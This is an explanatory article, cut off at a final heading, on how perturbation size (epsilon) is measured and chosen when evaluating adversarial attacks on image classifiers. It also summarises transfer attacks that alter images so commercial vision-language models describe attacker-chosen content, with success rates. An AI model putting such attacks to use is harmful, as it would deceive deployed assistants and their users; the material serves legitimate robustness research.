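# Perturbation size in adversarial robustness evaluation: attack strength, visible noise and the choice of epsilon

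## How perturbation size is measured

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. An attacker takes a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and changes the pixel values slightly so that the classifier gives it a different label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that the change could be hardly perceptible to a person, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different images. Researchers have since developed many attacks (methods for finding such changes) and defences (methods for building models that withstand them).

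Most results in this field come with an epsilon, the largest change that the attack may make. A success rate of 95% means little without it. Interpreting epsilon requires knowing the measure of size, the pixel scale and the image dimensions.

### Two norms on a four-pixel image

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, with one per pixel for a greyscale image and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour image. If x is the original list and x′ is the altered one, the perturbation is the list of differences, δ = x′ − x. A norm reduces δ to a single number that measures its size.

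The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value, ignoring the sign. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also use l0, which counts how many pixels changed.

A four-pixel greyscale image might have the values 100, 150, 200 and 50, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Here are three ways to alter it.

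| Perturbation | Altered image | l-infinity size | l2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| +8, −8, +8, −8 | 108, 142, 208, 42 | 8 | √(64 + 64 + 64 + 64) = 16 |
| +16, 0, 0, 0 | 116, 150, 200, 50 | 16 | √256 = 16 |
| +8, 0, 0, 0 | 108, 150, 200, 50 | 8 | √64 = 8 |

In a four-pixel image, changing every pixel by 8 and changing one pixel by 16 are the same size in l2, but the second change is twice as large in l-infinity. An l-infinity budget limits each pixel separately, so a budget of 8 lets the attacker change every pixel by 8 but no pixel by 16, however little the others change. An l2 budget limits the combined change, which the attacker can spread across many pixels or concentrate in one.

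### Reading 8/255

Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and many models use those numbers divided by 255, which gives a range of 0 to 1. An epsilon of 8/255 therefore means eight steps on the stored scale, or about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of its range, so a single step is the smallest change such a file can hold.

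Authors write the same perturbation size in several ways, sometimes within one paper. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives epsilon as 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and as 8 on a 0-to-255 scale for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On the 0-to-255 scale, the MNIST epsilon is 76.5, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 epsilon.

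Other papers round 8/255 to 0.031 or 0.03. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) lists 8/255 and 0.031 as separate settings for CIFAR-10. The difference rarely matters, but 0.031 is 7.9 steps of 1/255, so an attacker who has to save the image with whole-number pixel values can change each value by at most seven steps instead of eight.

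Epsilon is harder to interpret when a model rescales its inputs. The famous panda example from Goodfellow and colleagues has an epsilon of 0.007, which is one step of an 8-bit image on the internal scale of GoogLeNet, the network they attacked. A reader who assumed the 0-to-1 scale would calculate nearly two steps. Carlini and Wagner avoid this problem by stating that all their distances are on the 0-to-1 scale, where changing a greyscale pixel from fully off to fully on is a distance of 1.0, not 255.

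### Why epsilon needs a norm and an image size

If every value in an image changes by the same amount, the l2 size of the perturbation is that amount times the square root of d, where d is the number of values. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) give the general rule for an lp norm as ε_p = ε_∞ × d^(1/p) in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. A change of 8/255 in every value therefore has an l2 size of (8/255) × √d.

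| Image | Number of values (d) | √d | l2 size on the 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 grey pixels | 4 | 2 | 0.06 |
| 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 55.4 | 1.7 |
| 224×224, colour | 150,528 | 388 | 12.2 |

"Epsilon = 0.5" could describe very different attacks. As an l-infinity budget, it lets the attacker turn any image into uniform grey. As an l2 budget spread evenly over a 32×32 colour image, it changes each value by about 2.3 steps on the 0–255 scale. On a 224×224 colour image, the same l2 budget changes each value by about a third of a step, which would be lost when the image was saved with whole pixel values.

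Every perturbation within 8/255 in l-infinity has an l2 size of at most 1.74 on a 32×32 colour image, but an l2 budget of 1.74 also allows changes that the l-infinity limit forbids. It is just enough to turn one black pixel completely white. On the larger image, a budget of 12.2 is just enough to do the same to a block of seven by seven pixels. A model that withstands every l-infinity perturbation within 8/255 may therefore still fail against an l2 attack of the "equivalent" size.

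An l-infinity limit applies to each value separately, so it allows the same change per pixel at any image size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) reason in *RobustBench* that this makes the limit independent of image size. Their public leaderboard of defended classifiers, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used standardized benchmark of its kind, applies the same l-infinity limit to every model trained on the large photographs of ImageNet, whatever resolution the model takes in. However, the same change per pixel may affect a model differently at different resolutions.

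Goodfellow and colleagues use a model that only computes a weighted sum of its inputs to explain why the same epsilon can change the output more when an image has more pixels. The attacker changes each input by epsilon, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. These changes add up, so the output moves by epsilon times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues correct this rate. Networks with more inputs normally start training with smaller weights, so the effect should grow with the square root of the number of inputs instead. They prove this for common architectures before training and find in experiments that it persists afterwards, though strong regularization (a penalty on the model's sensitivity to its inputs) weakens it. By that rule, an epsilon of 8/255 has about seven times the effect on a 224×224 image that it has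 on a 32×32 one, so comparing l-infinity results at the same epsilon requires accounting for image size.

### Two ways to pose the attack

An attacker can fix the size of the perturbation and do as much damage as possible, or fix the damage and keep the perturbation as small as possible. Write f for the model, y for the correct answer and L for the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct answer a low score. A fixed-budget attack works on this problem:

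maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A minimum-norm attack works on this one:

minimise ‖δ‖ over all δ for which f(x + δ) gives a wrong answer

Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem of finding an adversarial image in its minimum-norm form, and Mądry and colleagues based their work on the fixed-budget form. Both forms require the altered image to stay within the valid range of pixel values.

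A fixed-budget attack doesn't try to minimize the perturbation, so a success at 8/255 doesn't show whether 3/255 would have been enough. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works, but its results tend to sit right at the edge of the wrong class, where a slight change in the model can undo them. No one can compute an exact solution to either problem for a large network. A failed fixed-budget attack therefore doesn't prove that no harmful perturbation exists. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, note that the distance a minimum-norm attack returns is only an upper bound on the true minimum. Missing a harmful perturbation or overestimating the minimum distance makes the model look more robust than it is.

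Most attacks use the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value would raise the loss, and how steeply. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full epsilon in the direction that raises the loss, producing patterns like the +8, −8, +8, −8 above. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient at each step, and brings the result back within the budget whenever it goes outside. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 model with 20 PGD steps of size 2 within a budget of 8. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled and RobustBench uses for its rankings, runs four attacks and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one is a minimum-norm attack, and one searches at random without using gradients.

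Gradient attacks of this sort are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker has access to the model's architecture and parameters. In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks that access and computes the perturbation on a substitute model, hoping it also works on the target.

### Robust accuracy, success rate and the curve between them

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues define robust accuracy at a given epsilon as the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation of size up to epsilon. Nobody can check every perturbation for a large network, so evaluators run attacks and report the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower it.

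The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal. It can differ from 100% minus the robust accuracy, because the two figures usually have different denominators. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) counts only the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack if any wrong answer will do, but counts all inputs if the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues classifies 87.3% of images correctly when they are clean and 45.8% under the 20-step attack. Of every 1,000 images, it therefore classifies 873 correctly before the attack and 458 after it, so the attack succeeds on 415 of 873, or 47.5%. Subtracting 45.8% from 100% would give 54.2%, which wrongly includes images that the model misclassifies without any attack.

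Plotting robust accuracy against epsilon gives the robustness curve. Suppose a model classifies five images correctly, and the smallest perturbations that fool it measure 2, 3, 5, 9 and 14 steps of 1/255. Robust accuracy is then 100% at 1/255, 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and zero from 14/255 onwards. A minimum-norm attack yields the whole curve in one run, since the distances only need to be sorted, whereas a fixed-budget attack must be run again for each budget. The true curve can never rise as epsilon grows, because every perturbation allowed at a small epsilon is also allowed at a larger one. If a measured curve does rise, the attack is probably faulty.

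### Threat models

Epsilon is one part of a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) uses this term for a description of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The threat model for the CIFAR-10 result above would be that the attacker seeks any wrong answer, has full access to the model, and may change each value by at most 8/255. The size limit is meant to keep the changes small enough that the correct answer stays the same.

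A claim of robustness holds only within its threat model. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to withstand l2 perturbations of up to 1.5. Fooling it with l-infinity perturbations below 0.1 is informative but does not disprove the claim. Although 0.1 is the smaller number, changing every value in a 32×32 colour image by 0.1 produces a perturbation with an l2 size of 5.5, which is above the 1.5 limit.

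Even within a fixed threat model, the success rate at a given epsilon is an imperfect measure of an attack, because it also depends on the model and on the size of epsilon. Goodfellow and colleagues reached a 99.9% error rate on MNIST with a single gradient step, one of the crudest attacks. Some of that rate is due to the method, but some is due to the weakness of the simple, undefended classifier and some to the large epsilon of 0.25, or about 64 steps out of 255. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software package of standard attacks, notes that in this setting a larger epsilon makes misclassification more likely but also makes the perturbation easier for a person to detect.

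## What makes one attack stronger than another

Researchers call an attack "stronger" either when it is allowed to make larger changes or when its method achieves more within the same distortion budget. Carlini and colleagues use the first sense when they write that attacks with more permitted distortion are "strictly stronger" than attacks with less. This is true by definition, since a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does. But they also tell evaluators to focus on the strongest attacks for a given threat model. The threat model already fixes the budget, so "strongest" there must refer to the method.

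Raising epsilon from 4/255 to 8/255 makes any competent attack succeed more often, so a higher success rate at a larger epsilon is not evidence of a better method. A fair comparison of attack methods therefore uses the same model, images, norm and epsilon.

A comparison of attacks should also account for computation, since a method can look stronger only because it ran for longer. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate does not change. They report that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with an epsilon of 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps. Attacks that cannot use gradients often need orders of magnitude more.

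Even a comparison that meets all these conditions can mislead if it uses the wrong epsilon.

### A linear example

The weighted-sum model that Goodfellow and colleagues used illustrates the problem. In this example, a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a 32×32 colour image by a weight of +1 or −1, adds the results, and labels the image "cat" if the total is above zero. A picture of a cat with a total of 24 has a margin of 24, the amount by which the attacker has to lower the total. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example ignores the rule that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.

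Three attacks each change every value by the full epsilon. They differ only in how often they pick the right direction. If a share p of the signs is right, the total falls by

3,072 × (2p − 1) × ε

because every wrong sign cancels a right one. With all the signs right, the attack needs an epsilon of 24/3,072, or about 2/255. With three quarters right, half of the changes cancel out and the attack needs about 4/255.

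Changes with random signs cancel almost completely. The average change in the total is zero, and the standard deviation is √3,072 × ε, or about 55ε. ε has to be about 110/255 for a change of one standard deviation in the attacker's favour to cross the margin, and only about one draw in six produces a change that large.

| Signs | Epsilon needed | Fall in the total at 3/255 | Fall in the total at 8/255 |
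|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 2/255 | 36 | 96 |
| Three quarters right | 4/255 | 18 | 48 |
| Random (one standard deviation) | 110/255 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

At 8/255 the first two attacks both succeed, so they look equally strong even though the second needs twice the perturbation of the first. At 3/255 only the first succeeds. At 1/255 both fail, so they look equal again. Random noise is almost certain to fail at all three sizes. Even at 8/255, crossing the margin would take a draw almost 14 standard deviations from the average.

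The two better attacks give different results on this image only when epsilon is between 2/255 and 4/255, and that range depends on the image and the model as much as on the attacks. If the margin were 96 instead of 24, the range would be 8/255 to 16/255, and both attacks would fail at 3/255. One would still need twice as large a perturbation as the other. This is a good reason to measure how large a perturbation each attack needs, as well as how often it succeeds at one size.

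A real test set contains images with many different margins, so success rates climb gradually as epsilon grows. They still reveal little about which attack is stronger at either extreme, because nearly every attack fails when epsilon is very small and nearly every attack succeeds when it is large. The second case is called saturation.

### Saturation on real classifiers

Attacks on undefended image classifiers reach their full effect at small budgets. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) ran AutoAttack at four l-infinity budgets. The table gives the accuracy of four of their models, in per cent, averaged over five runs. ResNet18 and ResNet50 are standard image classifiers, CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and the bird photographs show 200 species. The last model was trained on attacked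 images, a defence by Mądry and colleagues called adversarial training.

| Model | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18, undefended | 91.67 | 39.15 | 6.46 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNet18, undefended | 70.90 | 14.42 | 1.82 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Birds ResNet50, undefended | 73.72 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18, adversarially trained | 74.39 | 68.33 | 62.14 | 49.59 | 28.40 |

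The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so 0.04% is about four images. Doubling the perturbation budget from 4/255 to 8/255 on the undefended model can therefore make the attack succeed on at most about four more images.

The same difference in quality between two attacks can produce a large or a negligible gap in accuracy, depending on epsilon. A hypothetical attack that needed exactly twice as large a perturbation as AutoAttack on every image would leave the same accuracy at any epsilon as AutoAttack leaves at half that epsilon. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, it would leave 0.04% at 8/255, against AutoAttack's 0.00%. At 2/255 it would leave 39.15% against 6.46%, a gap of 33 percentage points.

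For the adversarially trained model, larger budgets are instead better for comparing attacks. The same weaker attack would trail by only 6 points at 2/255, but by 13 at 4/255 and 21 at 8/255. A budget of 8/255 is therefore reasonable for comparing attacks on a defended CIFAR-10 classifier but poor for comparing them on an undefended one. A 100% success rate at 8/255 against an undefended model shows that an attack works, but gives almost no information about whether it is stronger than other attacks.

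The bird classifier is an extreme case, since AutoAttack brings its accuracy close to zero at 1/255, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can hold. Image size may be part of the reason. The bird images measure 224×224 pixels, and the square-root rule of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues predicts that the same change per pixel has a larger effect on larger images. The number of classes also matters. CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images are the same size, yet accuracy at 1/255 is much lower with a hundred classes than with ten. No whole-step l-infinity budget separates good attacks from mediocre ones on the bird classifier, so an evaluator would have to use fractions of a step, pick a harder target, or measure the smallest perturbation directly.

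### When the budget is too small

Results on commercial AI systems show that evaluators should not always prefer a small epsilon. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The attacker alters one image so that the system describes the content of another image of the attacker's choice. These are transfer attacks, computed on openly available image models.

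The table compares an existing method, M-Attack, with the new one, M-Attack-V2, at three l-infinity budgets. Each cell gives M-Attack's success rate first and M-Attack-V2's second.

| Target | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 24% v 57% | 75% v 98% | 95% v 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% v 20% | 47% v 69% | 88% v 94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4% v 13% | 23% v 44% | 40% v 68% |

The gap between the two methods on Grok is widest at 4/255 (33 points) and shrinks to 5 points at 16/255. On GPT-6 Astra, it is narrowest at 4/255 (9 points) and grows to 28 points at 16/255. On Gemini, it is widest at 8/255. If Zhao and colleagues had tested only at 16/255, the new method would have looked like a marginal improvement on Grok and a large one on Astra, whereas testing only at 4/255 would have made the improvement look large on Grok and marginal on Astra.

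A budget that is too small for the target hides differences between attacks, as does one that is too large. The older attacks in the same experiment show the effect of a small budget even more clearly. At 4/255 on Astra, AnyAttack succeeded on 0% of the image pairs, and SSA-CWA and M-Attack on 4% each, so the three can't be ranked from those figures. At 16/255, their success rates were 28%, 11% and 40%, respectively.

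Each of these percentages comes from 100 pairs of images, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. The gap on Grok, where both methods succeed almost every time, is weak evidence that M-Attack-V2 is stronger. M-Attack failed on five pairs and M-Attack-V2 on none, but if the two methods were equally good, all five differences would still favour the same method about one time in sixteen.

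Results also varied by as much as 18 points between repeated tests. At 16/255, M-Attack-V2 reached 68% on Astra in the budget comparison, 60% in the paper's main comparison, and 53% in a larger test on 1,000 pairs. On a sibling model, GPT-6 Luna, it reached 58%, 76% and 61%. The commercial systems ran with their default random sampling, so the same image could get different answers. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, but the ordering of the attacks is more consistent. M-Attack-V2 beat M-Attack on all five systems at all three budgets in the budget comparison, and it still led by 25 points on Astra in the 1,000-pair test.

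An attack's success rate also depends on how success is defined. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored each answer on whether it carried the content of the attacker's chosen image, and the researchers counted a score above 0.3 as a success. They also report a stricter measure, the share of answers that matched every keyword people had written for the chosen image. By that measure, the attacks on Grok at 16/255 succeeded 40% and 50% of the time, instead of 95% and 100%. When success rates saturate, a stricter definition of success can therefore make it possible to compare attacks again.

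The table also shows whether the better method can match the other on half the perturbation budget. M-Attack-V2 at 8/255 succeeded slightly more often than M-Attack at 16/255 on Astra (44% against 40%) and Grok (98% against 95%), but less often on Gemini (69% against 88%). At 4/255, M-Attack-V2 fell short of M-Attack at 8/255 on all three systems. Comparing across budgets is closer to the second sense of strength than comparing two rates in the same column, because it estimates how much less perturbation the better method needs.

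Two attacks with the same l-infinity limit can differ in the size of their changes by other measures. At 16/255, M-Attack-V2 changed each pixel value by 0.039 on average (on the 0-to-1 scale) and M-Attack by 0.031, a difference Zhao and colleagues attribute to fuller use of the permitted range. Some of M-Attack-V2's lead at equal epsilon could therefore come from its larger average change, which the l-infinity norm does not measure. But this cannot explain why M-Attack-V2 at 8/255 did about as well on Astra and Grok as M-Attack at 16/255, because its average change at 8/255 was only 0.023.

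Computation could also explain part of the lead. Zhao and colleagues found that 100 steps of M-Attack-V2 outperformed 500 steps of M-Attack, but in the standard setting each step of M-Attack-V2 computes gradients for ten views of the image instead of one, so comparing step counts makes it look more efficient than it is. They also timed a reduced version that took about 9% longer per image than M-Attack. It still outperformed M-Attack by 13 points on Claude 3.7 and 6 points on GPT-4o, though these gains are smaller than the standard version's.

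### Measures that cover many budgets

Since no single epsilon suits every target, several researchers have proposed measures that use all or much of the robustness curve. The simplest is the median size of the smallest perturbation that an attack finds. For an attack without a size limit, Carlini and colleagues recommend the mean or median perturbation size as the most useful single number. The success rate of such an attack is uninformative because the attack should always succeed eventually, if only by turning the input into a real example of another class.

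Suppose two minimum-norm attacks run on the same five images, all of which the model classifies correctly when clean. Perturbation sizes are in units of 1/255.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest perturbation found, images 1 to 5 | 2, 3, 5, 9, 14 | 4, 2, 4, 10, 20 |
| Success rate at 4/255 | 40% | 60% |
| Success rate at 9/255 | 80% | 60% |
| Median size | 5 | 4 |
| Mean size | 6.6 | 8.0 |
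| Area under the robustness curve, up to 14/255 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Optimality index | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Attack B succeeds on more images at 4/255 and has the lower median distance, while attack A succeeds on more at 9/255 and has the lower mean. B needs a large perturbation on image 5, which raises its mean but not its median. The median doesn't depend on how large the distances are for the hardest images, as long as they stay in the upper half. The mean does, but if an attack finds no adversarial example for some image, that image's distance is infinite and so is the mean.

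The area under the full robustness curve equals the mean distance, counting zero for any image that the model already gets wrong. An image that first fails at size d counts as correct for every epsilon below d and as wrong from there on, so it contributes d to the average. Stopping the curve at a maximum epsilon caps each distance at that value. B scores 6.8 instead of 8.0 because the cap counts its distance of 20 as 14. A smaller area means a stronger attack, since accuracy falls at smaller epsilons.

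An area of 6.6 is hard to interpret without knowing how low it could have gone. AttackBench, a benchmark for attacks, deals with this by comparing each attack with the best results from a whole pool. Scionis and colleagues set out the calculation. For every image, take the smallest perturbation that any attack in the pool found. In the example these are 2, 2, 4, 9 and 14, which give an area of 6.2. The curve for these best results is the frontier, and the calculation stops at the epsilon where the frontier reaches zero accuracy, here 14/255. The optimality index of an attack is then

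(ρ₀ × ε_max − area of the attack) / (ρ₀ × ε_max − area of the frontier)

where ρ₀ is the accuracy on clean images and ε_max is the stopping point. For attack A this is (14 − 6.6)/(14 − 6.2), or 0.95. An attack that matches the frontier throughout scores 1, and one that breaks nothing within the range scores 0.

A score of 1 means that no other attack in the pool found a smaller perturbation. The true minimum may be smaller still, and adding a better attack to the pool can lower the score of every attack already in it. AttackBench also gives each attack the same number of queries (forward or backward passes through the model), so no attack gains an advantage by running for longer.

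Scionis and colleagues object that testing attacks one at a time misses how they complement each other. In the example, A and B each break a different image at 2/255, so together they break two. The researchers also found that some attacks made nearly all their progress within 100 or 200 queries out of a possible 1,000, so they divided a shared allowance of queries among several attacks. Under the l2 norm, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on 12 of 13 defences with 4,000 queries, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Under l-infinity, the figure was 10 of 13.

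In an earlier paper, *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) also judged attacks by area, but against a different baseline. They split well-known attacks into interchangeable components and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They plotted accuracy against budget for each attack and took the lowest accuracy at each budget, which gives the lower envelope of the curves. An attack ranks higher when there is less area between its curve and the envelope. The envelope uses the best single attack for each budget, whereas AttackBench uses the best attack for each image, so AttackBench's frontier can be lower. At 2/255 in the example, the envelope is at 80% accuracy and the frontier is at 60%.

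None of the 576 attacks was best at every budget, and rankings also changed with the target model. On MNIST under the l2 norm, the ten attacks that did best against an ordinary model had a median rank of 445 against an adversarially trained one. A claim that one attack is stronger than another is therefore poorly supported if it doesn't specify the model, even when it is based on an entire curve.

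Sheatsley and colleagues also show how a more popular measure, the budget an attack needs to push accuracy below 1%, can mislead. For l-infinity attacks on MNIST the results look sensible, at 0.29 for PGD, 0.24 for one of the self-adjusting versions of PGD in AutoAttack, and 0.22 for the best of the new combinations. Under l2, however, two attacks called DeepFool and FAB cut accuracy steeply at very small budgets but never quite got it below 1%. Because of the handful of images they could not break, both are scored as needing an infinite budget and rank behind 135 other l2 attacks.

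Area measures have a weakness of their own, which Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge: they reward consistency across the whole range of budgets. An attacker with a firm limit of 4/255 should choose attack B in the example, whatever the optimality index says. Large distances also count for more. The single hardest image supplies 14 of the 33 steps that make up attack A's total. Someone who cares about small perturbations can stop the curve earlier, but then has to justify the stopping point, which brings back some of the arbitrariness of choosing an epsilon. The full curve, with the median beside it, hides less than any of these scores. (The same difficulty arises with defences, whose rankings also change with epsilon.)

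### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" case

All these comparisons assume that each attack stayed within its stated budget. In late 2024, a group of experienced researchers published a result from an attack that had exceeded its budget.

The target was "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence that Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan had proposed earlier that year. It gives the classifier several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, takes predictions from several of the network's internal layers, and combines them with a voting rule. It does not use adversarial training, the basis of nearly every practical defence that has survived later attacks. In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its published code and ran AutoAttack on it at 8/255. Accuracy fell only to 62% on CIFAR-10, from 89% on clean images, and to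 48% on CIFAR-100, from 64%.

They suspected that the model only seemed robust because the attack was weak. The random noise and the voting rule both make the gradient less useful for finding adversarial examples, an instance of gradient masking. To check, they retrained the model's last layer so that every input had an adversarial example close by, then ran the original attack. It found one only 60% of the time. Because the attack so often missed adversarial examples known to exist, its failure to find them in the original model is weak evidence of robustness.

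Zhang and colleagues then wrote an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. It worked partly on a simplified copy of the model without the voting rule, averaged out the random noise, and refined its results over repeated rounds. They reported that accuracy on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs, dropped to 4% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would score 10%, and to 1% on CIFAR-100, where guessing would also score 1%.

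Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes what had gone wrong. Fort could not reproduce the result with code that tracked the size of the perturbation, and then found the reason in the attackers' own code. Each round of the attack correctly limited its changes to 8/255. But it measured them from the image that the previous round had produced, not from the original. If x₀ is the original image and xₖ is the image after round k, the code enforced

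‖xₖ − xₖ₋₁‖ ≤ 8/255

when it should have enforced

‖xₖ − x₀‖ ≤ 8/255

Under the first rule, the total perturbation after n rounds can reach n × 8/255. Fort measured 8/255 after the first round, then about 15.8/255, 23.6/255 and 30.5/255 after the next three. With the default of 20 rounds, the total could reach 160/255. One image Fort reproduces has a perturbation of 83/255, more than ten times the stated limit.

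A perturbation of 160/255 is more than enough to turn every image uniform grey, so no classifier could withstand it. In the linear example above, even random signs would succeed about one time in four at that size. Zhang and colleagues attributed the near-zero accuracy to a better method at 8/255, but the attack also had a much larger budget than they stated, so the result mixed the two senses of strength.

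Fort raised the problem in December 2024. The first author confirmed it the same day, and the senior author apologised publicly two days later. Zhang and colleagues then corrected the paper. With perturbations limited to 8/255, the attack cut accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

| Attack on the defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 62% | 48% |
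| Adaptive attack as first reported, up to 160/255 | 4% | 1% |
| Corrected adaptive attack, 8/255 | 11% | 14% |

Most of the original conclusion still holds. At the same epsilon, the adaptive attack is far stronger than AutoAttack in the second sense, and it reduces the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to about what guessing would give. The CIFAR-100 model's accuracy stays well above the 1% expected from guessing. With only 100 images, a difference of a few points could easily be chance, but a fall of 34 or 51 points is far too large for that.

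Fort maintains that the defence has "non-trivial" robustness. Using a larger variant that draws on all 54 layers of its network, Fort measured an accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 against attacks that stayed within 8/255. This does not contradict the corrected 14%, because Zhang and colleagues had attacked a smaller version from a public demonstration. Fort calls the figure preliminary. It comes from an attack run by one of the defence's inventors, and a better attack could still lower it. Even if it holds, it is less than half of the 48% that AutoAttack had suggested for the smaller version.

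The bug was hard to notice because the attack code checked the perturbation size in every round, and every check passed. A simple safeguard is to save the finished adversarial images and run a separate script that subtracts each original from its altered version and reports the largest difference. The script doesn't depend on how the attack works. In this case, it would have exposed the error by the second round, when the largest difference was 15.8/255.

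## When the perturbation changes the correct answer

The original label is valid for scoring a model on an altered image only if the correct answer has not changed. If an attacker redraws a handwritten 3 until people read it as a 5, the correct answer becomes 5. The usual scoring still compares the model's answer with the original label, so it marks "5" as wrong and "3" as right.

The limit on epsilon is meant to prevent this, on the assumption that small changes leave the correct answer alone. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, make the assumption explicit with a labelling oracle O, which stands for the answer a person would give. A model f is wrong on an altered image if

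f(x + δ) ≠ O(x + δ)

People can't label every perturbed input, so evaluators check whether f(x + δ) ≠ O(x) for perturbations within the budget, rather than whether f(x + δ) ≠ O(x + δ), where O is the label a person would give. The two checks agree only if every perturbation within the budget is label-preserving, meaning that O(x + δ) = O(x).

A perturbation can be visible without changing the correct answer. If an attacked photograph of a frog looks grainy but still shows a frog, the test is fair. The result is invalid only if the photograph now looks like something else, such as a deer. Redgrave and Czajka asked 330 people whether images had been perturbed, which measures visibility, but a person who notices the noise may still identify the subject correctly. For inputs other than images, perturbation size can matter even less. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker who disguises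 malware can change the program as much as they like, as long as it still does its harm.

### A limit no classifier can beat

For large budgets, a short proof shows that the assumption must fail. Take two images a and b with different correct answers, and suppose that they differ by at most 2ε in every pixel value. Their midpoint is m = (a + b)/2, and

‖m − a‖∞ = ‖m − b‖∞ = ‖a − b‖∞ / 2 ≤ ε

An attacker can therefore reach m from either image. For example, the four-pixel images (100, 150, 200, 50) and (116, 134, 184, 66) differ by 16 in each pixel, and m = (108, 142, 192, 58) is within 8 of both. Any classifier gives m a single label, which can't match the labels of both images, so it fails on at least one of them.

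At an epsilon of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, an attack can turn every image into the same uniform mid-grey. The classifier gives that grey image a single label, so under this attack it can be right only about images of that class. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed the rate expected from guessing, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, where the classes are equally common.

When epsilon is above 0.5, the attacker can turn any image into a reduced-contrast version of any other. At 0.6, for example, a black pixel can rise to 0.6 and a white one can fall to 0.4, so every image can be given any pattern of values between 0.4 and 0.6, a fifth of full contrast. At 1.0, the attacker can replace the image outright.

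Some published evaluations have used budgets in this range. Ling and colleagues built the DEEPSEC platform to compare attacks and defences under uniform conditions. DEEPSEC tested CIFAR-10 models at 0.1 and 0.2, about three and six times the usual budget, and some of its other experiments went up to 0.5 and 0.6. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, Carlini (2019) objects that the permitted distortion is "too large to be meaningful". Carlini argues that a bound is meant to ensure that the true label cannot change, and that a bound of 0.6 does not ensure this.

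The grey-image argument rules out 0.5 and 0.6, but 0.1 and 0.2 have to be judged by looking at the perturbed images. Carlini and colleagues write that noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images completely unrecognisable, while people can often still read an MNIST digit at 0.3. They offer these values as rough landmarks, not survey results. The difference makes sense because an MNIST digit is mostly white strokes on black, so at 0.3 the strokes stay at 0.7 or above and the background at 0.3 or below. Recognising a small colour photograph depends on much finer differences in shade.

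### Digits that turn into other digits

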